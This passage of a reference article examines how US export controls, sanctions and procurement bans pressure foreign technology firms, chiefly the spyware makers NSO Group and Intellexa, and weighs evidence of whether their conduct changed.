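# Market access denial as a lever over foreign AI developers' conduct

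## How governments deny a foreign firm access, and what would show that it works

Market access denial is a government's refusal to let a foreign firm buy from, sell to or raise money in its economy. Governments have long restricted trade with hostile states. In recent years some, chiefly the United States, have used similar measures against individual technology companies: makers of telecoms equipment and surveillance cameras, sellers of commercial spyware (software that governments buy to secretly break into phones and read their contents) and, most recently, developers of artificial intelligence.

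Some of these measures protect the government's own computers and can succeed even if the firm never changes. Others aim to change the firm's behaviour. A state has few ordinary means of influencing a company abroad, since it cannot inspect the company's offices or license its products at the source, but it can withhold something the company wants, such as chips, customers or investors. Whether closing a market can be said to change a foreign firm's conduct depends partly on the legal instrument, because instruments differ widely in what they cut off, and partly on what one accepts as evidence of change.

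### The Entity List

The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that need a licence, usually refused, to receive US goods, software or technology. The department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), first published it in February 1997 to warn about buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes. A BIS (2008) rule opened the list to foreign firms whose activities run against US national security or foreign policy interests, even if they have never misused an American product.

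A listing is a form of input denial because it cuts the firm off from things it buys. Anyone who wants to send the firm an item covered by its entry must first apply for a licence. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), the most common policy on these applications is a presumption of denial, meaning that officials start from refusal. Entries vary, and some cover only certain goods. BIS's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021) sets out the terms for two Israeli spyware makers, NSO Group and Candiru: a licence requirement for every item subject to US export rules, no exceptions, and a presumption of denial.

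BIS has no jurisdiction over imports, and it states in its FAQs that a listing does not prohibit Americans from buying from the firm. Nor do the export rules in themselves stop a bank from wiring the firm money. But BIS treats dealings of any kind with a listed firm as a "red flag" and advises caution, so banks and customers may avoid business that remains legal. If a listed firm loses American customers, the cause is therefore its reputation rather than a legal ban on buying from it.

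The End-User Review Committee decides which firms to add to the list and which to remove. Its members come from the departments of Commerce, which chairs it, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under BIS's published rule, the committee adds a firm by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote. A single department can therefore delay, but not permanently block, a delisting that all the others support. According to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a reprint of the regulation, a dissatisfied department can take the matter to a higher interagency committee, then to a review board and finally to the President. Neither the higher committee nor the board needs unanimity.

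A listed firm can request removal by writing to the committee's chair, in English, with its reasons and supporting documents. The committee has 30 days from receipt to review the request, but BIS conducts its own review first, which can add to the wait. The restrictions stay in force until the committee approves the removal and a notice appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. A refusal is final within the department. The regulation on these requests does not list any reforms that would earn removal. Firms do get removed, however. For example, Sandvine, which makes network-monitoring equipment, was added to the list in February 2024 and removed that October.

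A firm can also get around a listing through an affiliate, because a listing does not automatically cover legally separate subsidiaries, parents or sister companies unless they act as a front. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but suspended it six weeks later. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension through January 10, 2027. For now, a subsidiary with a new name is off the list until officials add it.

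### Frozen assets and barred investors

Financial sanctions are far more severe. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of Specially Designated Nationals. According to *Goetz v. Gacki*, a 2025 court opinion in a sanctions case, being listed freezes all of a person's assets that are in the United States or under the control of anyone there, and bars Americans from dealing with the person at all. Listing a firm therefore combines input denial, a sales ban and a financing ban.

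An investment ban is narrower because it affects a firm's shareholders and its cost of capital but does not restrict sales of its cameras or software. In June 2021, President Biden forbade Americans to buy or sell the publicly traded securities of companies in China's defence and surveillance technology sectors (*United States Makes Efforts to Curb Misuse of Surveillance Technology*, 2022).

OFAC is also more open than Commerce about wanting sanctioned parties to reform. On its page for removal requests, OFAC says the ultimate goal of sanctions is "to encourage changes in behavior", and on the form it invites applicants to propose remedial steps that would remove the basis for the sanction. According to a separate OFAC guide, a petitioner can claim a change in circumstances by showing that it took steps after the sanction to remove the reason for it. OFAC still decides whether those steps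 are enough.

### Procurement bans and the spyware order

A procurement ban stops a government from buying a firm's products. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 created a council of agencies that assesses risky suppliers and recommends exclusion or removal. The Director of National Intelligence can turn a recommendation into an order for the intelligence agencies, the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies and the Secretary of Defense for the military. According to Crowell & Moring's *Off the (Supply) Chain* (2025), the intelligence director published the first such order, against the software company Acronis, only in September 2025. Nagle's *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security followed in July 2026 with an order removing the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek's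 products from civilian agencies' systems.

These orders also bind the agencies' suppliers, and the one against Acronis has no end date. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) explains that federal contractors must check for new orders at least every three months, search their own supply chains for the excluded products and report any they find within three business days. A software maker can therefore lose corporate customers who would rather drop a product everywhere than track where they use it.

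Congress has written other procurement bans into law. One, in effect since June 30, 2026, bars the Pentagon from signing, renewing or extending contracts with companies on its list of Chinese military companies (the Section 1260H List) or with companies they control, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains.

These bans give the supplier little chance to gain access by changing its conduct, but a US measure on spyware is an exception. The White House's *Executive Order 14093* (2023) forbids federal agencies to use commercial spyware operationally when they determine that it poses significant security risks to the US government, or significant risks of improper use by a foreign government or person. It does not restrict private buyers, permits testing and research, and allows waivers of up to a year in extraordinary circumstances. Agencies judge the vendor as well as the product. They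 can rule out a vendor because a customer used its spyware to intimidate journalists or dissidents, or because it supplies governments that the State Department's human rights reports credibly link to systematic political repression.

The same order requires agencies, before they prohibit a product, to consider whether the vendor has removed the risk, for example by cancelling the contracts that created it, taking other verifiable action against continuing misuse, or helping US efforts to counter it. Of the American instruments described here, this provision comes closest to conditional access, in which a firm keeps or regains access by meeting stated requirements on its conduct. But officials only have to weigh these steps, so a vendor that cancels its worst contracts still has no right to a sale.

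### Equipment bans and blocked services

Most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, before anyone may import, market or sell them in the United States (Morrison Foerster, *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, 2026). Equipment on the FCC's Covered List cannot get this authorisation, so companies cannot sell it to households and businesses as well as the state. The FCC lists what national security authorities tell it to list, without judging the risk itself. The list it published in May includes equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision and Dahua (FCC, 2026).

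For years a firm could keep selling equipment authorised before the FCC added it to the Covered List. The FCC adopted a procedure for closing that gap (FCC 2025). In June 2026 it barred further imports and marketing of older equipment that it had listed by 2024, according to *Recent 2026 Covered List Changes*, a summary by the testing laboratory BACL.

The list used to name suppliers, but it now restricts whole categories of foreign-made technology, including routers and drones (Badgi, 2026, *The FCC Covered List*). Makers can apply for a Conditional Approval, which exempts named products, usually for a limited time. Netgear's home routers have one until October 1, 2027. Approval depends on whether a device poses an unacceptable security risk, not on how the company treats its customers or whom it sells to, so it gives little leverage over either.

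Governments can also block an app or online service. The mildest form covers only official devices. For example, US procurement rules bar TikTok from government and contractor systems, a ban that DHS's *FAR Class Deviation 25-23* restates. More broadly, governments can order app stores or internet providers to stop carrying the service, or order the company to stop serving residents. Officials can impose and lift such a block quickly, so it is a more convenient bargaining tool than a listing that needs a unanimous vote to undo. It does not stop people from using software they have already downloaded and can run themselves.

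### Conduct, finances and customers

A firm under one of these measures can change in its conduct, its finances or its customers, and accounts of blacklisting often conflate the three. Conduct is what the firm builds, whom it agrees to supply and what safeguards it applies. Finances are its revenue, debts and ability to raise money. Customers are the buyers who stay, leave or arrive. Only changes in conduct bear directly on whether denial changed how the firm behaves.

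Financial harm is the easiest of the three to see, because lenders, rating agencies and courts produce figures on it, and officials tend to cite it. But a company short of money may behave worse. Compliance staff are an obvious cut because they bring in no revenue. If respectable buyers leave, the firm has more reason to accept buyers it once turned down. Its owners may sell the technology to someone with fewer scruples, or its engineers may leave and start again under another name.

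Bankrupting a spyware company may be enough to stop the harm it does, if its capability disappears with it. But buyers can go elsewhere after a firm is incapacitated in this way. *United States Makes Efforts to Curb Misuse of Surveillance Technology* predicted in 2022 that other firms would enter the spyware market even if NSO left it. Incapacitation also doesn't show whether a firm that survives the measure will reform.

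Evidence of changed conduct has to come from what the firm does. It can include cancelled contracts, forensic evidence that attacks on journalists stopped, or sworn testimony about sales. A new human rights policy on the company's website is weak evidence until someone outside the company can check it against sales. The most persuasive evidence would be a costly step that the listing government had asked for, that the firm had refused before the listing, and that comparable unlisted firms did not take.

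### Lawsuits, exposure, debt and the home state

Even a real change in conduct may have a cause other than the blacklisting, because the scandal that leads a government to blacklist a firm usually creates other pressures too. NSO's case shows how hard it is to separate them. WhatsApp sued the company in October 2019, and in July 2021 seventeen media organisations published the Pegasus Project, an investigation into misuse of NSO's main product. The US Commerce Department blacklisted the firm on November 3, 2021. Five days later a US appeals court rejected NSO's claim to immunity in the WhatsApp case, and on November 23 Apple sued as well. By early 2022 NSO was in danger of defaulting on its debts, but that fact alone can't show how much each pressure contributed.

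Each rival explanation, however, predicts something slightly different. A lawsuit hurts a firm through damages, legal costs and court orders, so its effects should follow rulings. Press exposure should drive customers away before any government listing, and should also hurt firms that journalists exposed but no government listed. If debt caused the firm's trouble, its accounts should show strain in earlier years, and its lenders should already have been nervous.

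The effect of the home state's policy is harder to isolate. NSO needs Israel's permission to export, so a change in its customers may reflect a decision by Israel's defence ministry. One sign of this would be every Israeli spyware firm, listed or not, changing whom it supplies at the same time. But the home government may be reacting to the foreign listing, in which case the listing worked through that government's policy. Timing and documents can sometimes show whether this happened. A home state can also weaken the measure by licensing sales that the foreign government wanted stopped or by lobbying for the firm's removal from the list.

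### When reform pays

A simple rule helps to keep the firm's side of the bargain in view. It is this reference's own device and comes from no study. Let V be the value to the firm of regaining access and C the cost of reform. Let r be the chance of regaining access after reform, and n the chance of regaining it without reform. A firm that reforms can expect r × V − C; one that sits tight can expect n × V. It reforms if

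(r − n) × V > C.

Suppose V = 100, C = 45 and r = 0.7. If the firm has a one in ten chance of getting back in without changing anything (n = 0.1), reform brings an expected gain of (0.7 − 0.1) × 100 = 60. This exceeds the cost of 45, so the firm reforms. If n is 0.4, the gain falls to 30 and the firm does better to wait, even though the penalty is the same. With these numbers, the firm does better to reform only when n is below 0.25.

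The gap between r and n matters as much as the severity of the measure. If officials would never readmit the firm, or would readmit it regardless, r equals n, the left side is zero and no penalty is large enough. A ban on all foreign-made routers comes close to this case for human rights, because a maker that improves its record barely changes its chance of readmission. The unanimity rule for leaving the Entity List lowers r, as does the absence of published criteria, since a firm cannot be sure which reforms will satisfy five departments. A change of government in Washington, a trade deal or an unlisted subsidiary that can buy what the parent cannot all raise n.

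Verification also affects the gap between n and r. If officials cannot tell real reform from a convincing imitation, a firm that fakes reform has nearly the same chance of readmission as one that reforms, at a much lower cost, so n rises towards r.

V and C depend on the firm. Losing American suppliers does little harm to a company that can buy equivalents elsewhere. For a spyware vendor that earns most of its money from abusive governments, C may be most of the business, in which case even a perfectly credible offer fails. The rule treats the firm as a single calculating owner with two options, but real firms can reform partially and their managers can disagree. It also ignores the effect on other companies, which may improve their conduct to avoid being listed themselves.

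### What research on sanctions finds

Most research on economic sanctions concerns pressure on states, so it applies only loosely to firms. The standard collection of cases is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg (third edition, 2007). They scored each episode from 1 to 4 for how far the target gave way and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed, and counted it as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. About a third of the episodes succeeded, and about half did when the demand was modest. This is mildly encouraging for anyone asking a company to drop a few customers, since that is a smaller demand than asking a regime to give up power.

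The contribution score is a matter of judgement, and Robert Pape attacked it in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). He re-examined the 40 cases that an earlier edition counted as successes and accepted five. He argued that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others. His standard is severe, but the dispute is the problem of rival explanations on a larger scale, because much of the disagreement about success rates is about what caused the outcomes.

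Both counts also rest on a skewed sample. A target that expects to give in has good reason to do so when threatened, before sanctions harm it, and such cases tend to be missing from lists of imposed sanctions. Daniel Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) found that many disputes ended at the threat stage, and with larger concessions than those that went on to sanctions. Lists of imposed sanctions therefore over-represent stubborn targets and make the tool look less effective than it is.

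The public record on firms can make access denial look either less or more effective than it is. Some successes go unrecorded because a vendor that quietly drops a client after an embassy's warning leaves no trace. Some failures are missed too, because researchers and reporters follow notorious firms rather than the obscure company that changes its name and carries on. Governments also have more reason to announce a delisting they can present as reform. A success rate calculated from the few well-known blacklistings would therefore be close to meaningless. Individual cases can still show how a firm changed or avoided changing, provided someone has traced its conduct separately from its finances.

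## NSO Group after the 2021 Entity List designation

NSO Group, an Israeli company founded in 2010, makes Pegasus, the best-known commercial spyware. Pegasus lets its operator read a phone's messages, listen to calls and switch on the microphone. Early versions required the target to tap a link, but later ones could also use a zero-click exploit, which breaks in through a flaw in an app or operating system without any action by the owner. NSO sells only to governments and says they use Pegasus against terrorism and serious crime.

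The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed NSO Group, citing evidence that NSO and Candiru had supplied spyware to foreign governments that used it to target officials, journalists, activists, academics and embassy workers. A month after the listing, Reuters reported that someone had used NSO's spyware to hack the iPhones of at least nine State Department employees. BIS did not name contracts that NSO should cancel or safeguards it should add, so the company did not know what would get it removed from the list.

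### Debt and dwindling cash

NSO's finances were already weak when the US added it to the Entity List. The private equity firm Novalpina Capital had bought a majority stake in 2019, and the company had about $500 million of debt. Most of the figures up to September 2021 in the table below come from Bloomberg News' *NSO Group Burned Up Most of Its Cash* (2021), which drew on documents given to NSO's lenders and on an unnamed person with knowledge of the matter. The later figures come from WhatsApp's lawsuit against the company.

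| Period | Revenue | Profit, loss and cash |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About $250 million | |
| 2019 | Just over $290 million | |
| 2020 | $225 million to $243 million, depending on the source | $50 million of cash at the start of the year; a $30 million credit line fully drawn |
| January to September 2021 | $176 million | Operating income of $45 million; cash in the Pegasus unit down from $44 million to $16 million |
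| November 2021 | | Entity List designation |
| 2023 | Not public | Loss of $9 million; $8.8 million in the bank |
| 2024 | Not public | Loss of $12 million; $5.1 million in the bank |

By Bloomberg's figures, NSO's revenue fell by more than a fifth in 2020 and had only partly recovered by the following autumn. In the third quarter of 2021, sales were 4.4% lower than a year earlier and operating profit was down 24%. The Pegasus Project was published at the start of that quarter, so bad publicity may have begun to reduce NSO's sales, though the fall in sales was small.

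Management's own choices caused much of the cash shortage. Bloomberg News reported that NSO had put money into a system for taking over hostile drones and into a data-analysis platform, hoping both would give it a future beyond Pegasus. In 2020 it had also paid shareholders $15 million, using nearly half of its credit line. The partners in Novalpina, which owned NSO, fell out in 2021, and that summer the fund's investors handed control of the fund to Berkeley Research Group, a consultancy.

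NSO's finances deteriorated quickly after the listing. In November 2021 the rating agency Moody's cut its credit rating to Caa2, eight levels below investment grade, partly because of its shrinking cash. On December 17 Jefferies, the bank that administered the company's loans, told lenders it intended to resign from that role. By then, traders were quoting the debt at 60 to 70 cents on the dollar. NSO later defaulted. Its lenders, including Credit Suisse and Senator Investment Group, took over the parent company through foreclosure in 2023, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Omri Lavie, one of NSO's founders, emerged in control.

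NSO survived but is much smaller. Reuters put its workforce at about 700 in August 2022, when NSO announced around 100 job cuts. By the WhatsApp trial in 2025, it had between 350 and 380 employees. *Eight things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2025) reported from the trial transcripts that NSO was spending about $10 million a month, mostly on salaries. This must be total spending, because a net outflow that large would have emptied its bank account within weeks. If NSO spent at the same rate throughout 2024 and lost $12 million, it took in roughly $108 million, little more than a third of its 2019 revenue. This estimate is rough because an accounting loss differs from a cash outflow and NSO may not have spent at that rate all year.

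NSO let half its staff go but still raised its research and development spending, from $52 million in 2023 to $59 million in 2024. That was about half of everything it spent, if the monthly figure is right. The increase suggests that NSO was protecting its core product.

### How much the listing added

NSO already had too much debt and too little cash before it was added to the Entity List in November 2021. The listing probably made both problems harder to escape, by affecting NSO's dealings with banks, suppliers and buyers in different ways.

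The evidence that the listing influenced banks is only suggestive. Jefferies gave up its role as administrator six weeks after the listing, although the export rules did not require it to. But it may have done so because it expected a default and a restructuring, which was reasonable by then. The evidence on sales is also tentative, as The Record reports only that people think the blacklisting reduced them.

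The listing's direct legal effect was on suppliers, and there is little public evidence that restricting them harmed NSO. Amazon had already shut down accounts linked to the company in July 2021, in response to the Pegasus Project, so at least one important supplier left because of press exposure. Later infections showed that NSO's engineers still found new ways into up-to-date iPhones despite the loss of American inputs.

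The clearest effect was on attempts to sell the company. In June 2022 The Washington Post, the Guardian and Haaretz reported that L3Harris, an American defence contractor, was in talks to buy NSO's hacking technology and perhaps take on some of its staff. A senior White House official told them that such a deal would raise serious counterintelligence and security concerns, and that a purchase by an American company would not automatically take NSO off the list. The New York Times reported the following month that L3Harris had ended the talks. The White House's open opposition and a listing that could remain in force after the sale explain that outcome better than NSO's debt alone, since a cheap, distressed company often attracts buyers.

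The closure of QuaDream, another Israeli spyware maker, suggests some caution in attributing NSO's difficulties to the Entity List. QuaDream sold a rival iPhone hacking tool and was never listed. In April 2023, Microsoft and Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates spyware, published accounts of its product. Within days, the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist reported that the company was closing. It had reportedly been struggling for some time. Exposure, debt and tighter Israeli licensing can evidently put a spyware company out of business without an American listing.

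NSO already had a serious debt problem, and the listing most likely left it unable to refinance or sell its way out in 2022. That financial harm was real, but it is weak evidence of how NSO treated its customers' victims.

### Which customers left

In its 2021 transparency report, NSO reported having 60 customer agencies in 40 countries. In June 2022, one of its lawyers told a European Parliament inquiry that the company had fewer than 50 customers. A later company report put the number in the mid-fifties, in 31 countries. By NSO's own figures, then, the number of customers fell modestly and may have partly recovered, while the number of countries fell by about a quarter.

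The company also publishes figures for business it gave up over human rights, which TechCrunch compared in January 2026. In the 2021 report, NSO said it had disconnected five customers since 2016, at a cost of more than $100 million in revenue. For 2022 and 2023, it reported suspending or terminating six customers, at a cost of $57 million. For 2024, it reported cutting off one customer and turning down more than $20 million of new business. According to Franceschi-Bicchierai, evidence in the WhatsApp case gave another count, of ten government clients disconnected for abuse.

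If these claims are true, NSO did at times give up considerable revenue by dropping abusive clients. But many of the terminations came before the listing. Bloomberg News' source said that between 2019 and late 2021 NSO had shut off at least seven customers, whose contracts were worth $80 million to $100 million a year. Either the scandals and the WhatsApp lawsuit were enough to prompt those decisions, or NSO acted of its own accord. The six terminations reported for 2022 and 2023 are consistent with the listing having added pressure, but outsiders cannot check who the customers were, or whether NSO dropped them for abuse or for commercial reasons.

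The main complaint about NSO's transparency reports is that they omit the names of customers it has dropped and the findings of its investigations. The report for 2025, released in January 2026, was even less informative. According to TechCrunch, it left out how many customers NSO had and how many it had rejected, investigated or cut off. John Scott-Railton, a senior researcher at Citizen Lab, told TechCrunch that nothing in the report allowed outsiders to verify the company's claims. A firm that had spent heavily on reform and wanted the US government to notice would have had good reason to publish more detail.

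There is also some evidence that the listing put pressure on NSO to sell to riskier customers. The Financial Times reported in 2022 that Shalev Hulio, then chief executive, had proposed easing the cash shortage that followed the listing by resuming sales to customers NSO classed as "elevated risk". It is not publicly known whether any such sale went through. The proposal made commercial sense because some of the riskiest customers paid the most. At the trial NSO gave $7 million as its standard price for European governments, plus $1 million for covert methods of infection, whereas Saudi Arabia reportedly paid $55 million and Mexico $61 million. These sums may cover different periods and different numbers of phones, but a company that promised to sell only to low-risk democracies could apparently lose a lot of revenue.

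### Israel narrows the market

A change in Israeli policy probably affected NSO's customer list more than any decision the company made. In late November 2021, about three weeks after the listing, Calcalist reported that the defence ministry had cut the number of countries to which Israeli companies could sell offensive cyber tools from 102 to 37. The countries removed included Mexico, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In December the ministry announced a stricter declaration for foreign buyers to sign, promising to use the tools only against terrorism and serious crime and accepting that criticism of a government is neither.

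The new rules applied to every Israeli vendor, whether or not Washington had listed it. If NSO lost a Gulf client after that date, this may be because it could no longer get an export licence. The American listing may still have contributed, since the timing suggests that Israel was responding to it, and Israeli officials had an obvious interest in preventing further listings. But the listing was not their only reason to act, because they had also been embarrassed in July, when the Pegasus Project found President Macron's number on a list of possible targets.

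If the American measure did influence Israel, that was its most important result, because a licensing authority can stop a sale outright and sees contracts that foreign officials never do. The weakness of relying on Israel was that it wanted the pressure on its industry to end. Axios reported in June 2022 that Israeli officials were asking the Biden administration to take NSO off the list.

Demand remained after the licences were gone. In a deposition played to the jury in the WhatsApp case, Yaron Shohat, Hulio's successor, said he believed competitors had developed capabilities like NSO's since 2019, Courthouse News reported. He had an interest in making NSO look unexceptional, but if he was right, a government that lost Pegasus could turn to a competitor.

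### Infections since the listing

The most direct evidence about conduct comes from phones. Investigators look for traces of Pegasus in a device's records and match them to servers or exploits already linked to NSO. They have continued to find the spyware on the phones of journalists and activists. Citizen Lab reported in 2023 that NSO's customers had used at least three new zero-click methods against civil society in 2022, with Mexican human rights defenders among the targets. Pegasus infected the iPhone of Galina Timchenko, the publisher of the exiled Russian news outlet Meduza, in February 2023. In Jordan, the digital rights group Access Now and its partners identified about 35 people targeted with Pegasus, with cases as late as September 2023.

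The latest confirmed cases are from Serbia, where a student-led protest movement has challenged the government since late 2024. Starks (2026), in *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists*, reported that Citizen Lab had traced a zero-click Pegasus attack on a student activist between December 2025 and January 2026. It was the group's first forensic confirmation of a Pegasus infection in 2026. The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights organisation, counted 14 people targeted with some form of spyware around the local elections in March. In October, Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reported a 2026 Pegasus infection on the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the students.

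Such findings can't provide a rate of abuse, so there is no good way to tell whether abuse is more or less common than it was before 2021. Investigators examine only the phones that people bring to them, often after a warning from Apple, and can seldom prove which agency was behind an attack. The number of confirmed cases in a year may rise because more people had their phones checked.

The Serbian cases show that abuse has not stopped, and they are hard to attribute to old contracts. A zero-click exploit stops working when Apple repairs the flaw it relies on, and Apple has now repaired the one used in the exploit that investigators found on the student's phone. For a customer to break into iPhones in the winter of 2025, four years after the listing, NSO had to supply a method that still worked. NSO says it halts any abuse it discovers.

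How much NSO Group can discover is now disputed in Poland. *NSO Group had 'full access' to data collected through spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports that prosecutors there allege the previous government, led by the Law and Justice party, used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. A parliamentary inquiry heard 77 witnesses and produced a report of about 700 pages. According to naTemat's *Raport o Pegasusie i co dalej?*, the inquiry referred 11 people to prosecutors, including the former ministers Zbigniew Ziobro and Mariusz Kamiński. In early December 2026, prosecutors announced that they had charged nine people over the use of Pegasus.

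Poland's Internal Security Agency concluded that the anti-corruption bureau that ran Pegasus, NSO's spyware, never fully controlled it. Smalley (2026) reported in *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government* that NSO kept exclusive control of the server that infected phones, and that the bureau lacked the passwords to many administrator accounts. Prime Minister Donald Tusk, himself a target, went further and said NSO had full access to the information collected. NSO has long denied that it can see what its customers gather, and Starks (2026) reported in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* that the company did not reply to questions about Tusk's statement.

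The Polish surveillance mostly predates the listing, so it is not evidence of how NSO responded. Control of an infection server is also narrower than access to stolen messages, but it still undermines the idea that a spyware vendor cannot see how its product is used after delivery. Amnesty International, which has analysed internal NSO documents, says the company runs the delivery infrastructure and monitors customers' systems. A company in that position could refuse to infect certain phones, or keep records for an outside auditor. Conditions on its conduct would therefore be technically feasible if a government chose to set them.

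### What the WhatsApp case changed

In a lawsuit, Meta's WhatsApp accused NSO of using WhatsApp's servers to attack about 1,400 users in 2019. The lawsuit, rather than the Entity List designation, could plausibly explain anything NSO did after 2021.

The lawsuit alone did not stop NSO from infecting phones through WhatsApp. Court filings made public in November 2024 showed that the company developed another way to do so after WhatsApp sued, and used it until at least May 2020. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton held NSO liable for violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law. A jury then awarded $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages, according to *Trial victory for Meta and WhatsApp in spyware case*, an account by Meta's trial lawyers at Davis Polk.

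NSO objected that the punitive award was more than 376 times the compensation and far beyond its means, CTech, Calcalist's English edition, reported. In October 2025 Hamilton reduced the award to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million, for a total of roughly $4.4 million including compensation. She also issued a permanent injunction barring NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users. NSO appealed and asked for the injunction to be paused in the meantime. It argued that the ban threatened its existence and its chances of working for the US government, CyberScoop reported that November.

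Damages did not cause NSO's default or the creditors' takeover, because both came before the finding of liability, although years of legal bills probably worsened its finances. The injunction specified exactly what NSO had to stop doing, which the Entity List never has, and the company treated it as a threat to its survival.

Whether NSO obeyed the court order is unresolved. On June 8, 2026, Meta announced that it had disrupted new phishing attempts against WhatsApp users and would ask the court to hold NSO in contempt (The Straits Times, *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO*, 2026). Meta said the attempts targeted fewer than ten people, mainly in Jordan and Lebanon (Jungco, *Meta: NSO Tried Targeting WhatsApp Users Despite Court Order*, 2026). Its evidence was a declaration by one of its security engineers, who had found 23 new accounts with technical features the company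 associated with NSO's testing.

Judge Hamilton refused WhatsApp's request to hold NSO in contempt on October 16. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reported that Hamilton found the evidence short of the "clear and convincing" standard and thought Meta had taken a calculated risk by withholding detail. Meta feared that explaining how it had identified the accounts would teach spyware companies to avoid detection. Apple had given a similar reason for dropping its own lawsuit against NSO in 2024. Meta's failure to prove a breach does not establish that NSO complied.

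Officials who wanted to readmit a spyware company on conditions would face the same difficulty. Phone makers, messaging services and research groups are best placed to catch a violation, but their methods become less useful each time they explain them in public. Unlike a party in open court, an agency could at least receive such evidence in confidence.

### Reform, new owners and lobbying

NSO considered a drastic change of conduct in December 2021, when it was discussing a sale to two American funds. Under the plan, Pegasus would either be shut down or be brought under one owner with the company's other products. Bloomberg News' source described this as a bet that American ownership would improve the company's standing. No sale followed, and NSO kept Pegasus running. The idea that a new owner could solve the problem outlasted the proposal to shut Pegasus down.

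The changes of management were not a clean break either. Hulio resigned in August 2022. His replacement, Shohat, had been chief operating officer since May 2019, according to a deposition transcript published by Meta (2025), so he held a senior post during the WhatsApp attack and the Pegasus Project. Gee (2024) found in *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware* that Hulio had moved into new cybersecurity ventures with old NSO colleagues.

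NSO's appeals to Washington have relied heavily on the usefulness of its product. In November 2023, a month after the Hamas attack on Israel, its lawyers asked for an urgent meeting with Secretary of State Antony Blinken and cited the threat of terrorism, The Intercept reported. This argument for removing NSO from the Entity List is that the United States needs the tool, and it would be equally strong if NSO had changed nothing.

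US investors finally took control of NSO in October 2025. A company spokesman told TechCrunch that the group had invested tens of millions of dollars and that NSO would keep its headquarters in Israel and remain under Israeli regulation. Calcalist named the film producer Robert Simonds as the group's leader. The new owners made David Friedman, President Trump's first ambassador to Israel, executive chairman, and both Shohat and Lavie left. Friedman told The Wall Street Journal that he expected the administration to consider NSO's technology if it would keep Americans safer. The 2023 executive order on spyware would still be an obstacle to sales to the US government.

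Paragon, another spyware company founded in Israel, had set a precedent for the strategy. An American investment firm bought it in late 2024. In August 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement revived a suspended $2 million contract with Paragon, a few months after researchers had found its spyware on the phones of journalists and activists in Europe. Paragon was never on the Entity List, so it had less to overcome, but to NSO its case still showed that a company could win American business through a change of owner.

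Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at Access Now, told TechCrunch in January 2026 that NSO's new leadership and transparency report were part of a campaign to get off the list. The record supports her, since the steps that outsiders can confirm are a sale, political appointments and lobbying. The only evidence for steps that would count as reform, such as terminated contracts and refused deals, comes from NSO, and the most important of them began before the listing. NSO may well have judged that reform would do little to improve its chances of removal.

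NSO's campaign for removal from the Entity List has not succeeded so far. Ynetnews' *WhatsApp accuses Israel's NSO of renewed spyware campaign against users worldwide* noted that the company was still on the list in June 2026, and no removal had been reported by early December. Scott-Railton said of the WhatsApp allegations that NSO was making an excellent case for staying on the list (Citizen Lab, *WhatsApp Accuses NSO of Fresh Pegasus Targeting*, 2026).

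## Intellexa and Candiru: sanctions, new company names and new owners

NSO Group kept its name through every change of owner, so any supplier checking the Entity List could recognise it. Intellexa is harder to identify because it sells Predator, a phone spyware that competes with Pegasus, through a changing group of companies in several countries. A blacklist of named companies applies only to those that officials have already found.

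### A vendor in many pieces

Tal Dilian, a former commander in Israeli military intelligence, founded Intellexa. Cytrox, a company in the group, developed the Predator spyware, which governments have used since at least 2019. Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified* places the group's legal entities in Greece, Ireland, Hungary, North Macedonia and elsewhere. According to Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025), an analysis of leaked company files, Intellexa has also marketed Predator as Helios, Nova, Green Arrow and Red Arrow.

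Some of the connected businesses did not look much like spyware companies. Recorded Future, an American company that sells intelligence on hackers, recounts findings by the Czech outlet Investigace.cz in *Predator Still Active, with New Client and Corporate Links Identified* (2025). Cytrox's listed director in the Czech Republic was a pensioner from a village near Ostrava who had not heard of Intellexa. Greek police records showed that Intellexa had paid nearly €3 million to a Czech bistro owner and programmer and three of his companies, for unspecified services. Recorded Future then found that Predator customers' servers regularly exchanged data with machines linked to a fourth Czech company, headquartered in a building owned by one of the bistro owner's firms.

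Vögele (2025) used trade records to trace shipments in *Intellexa's Global Corporate Web*, a later Recorded Future study. In September 2023, two months after the first US listing, a company that Vögele ties to the Czech businesses shipped about $113,500 worth of products to a distributor in the Philippines, where Recorded Future had separately found a likely Predator customer.

An American supplier that received an order from such a firm would not find the firm on the Entity List. The suspended rule on majority-owned subsidiaries would not cover the firm either if its owner on paper is an outsider.

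### From export controls to frozen assets

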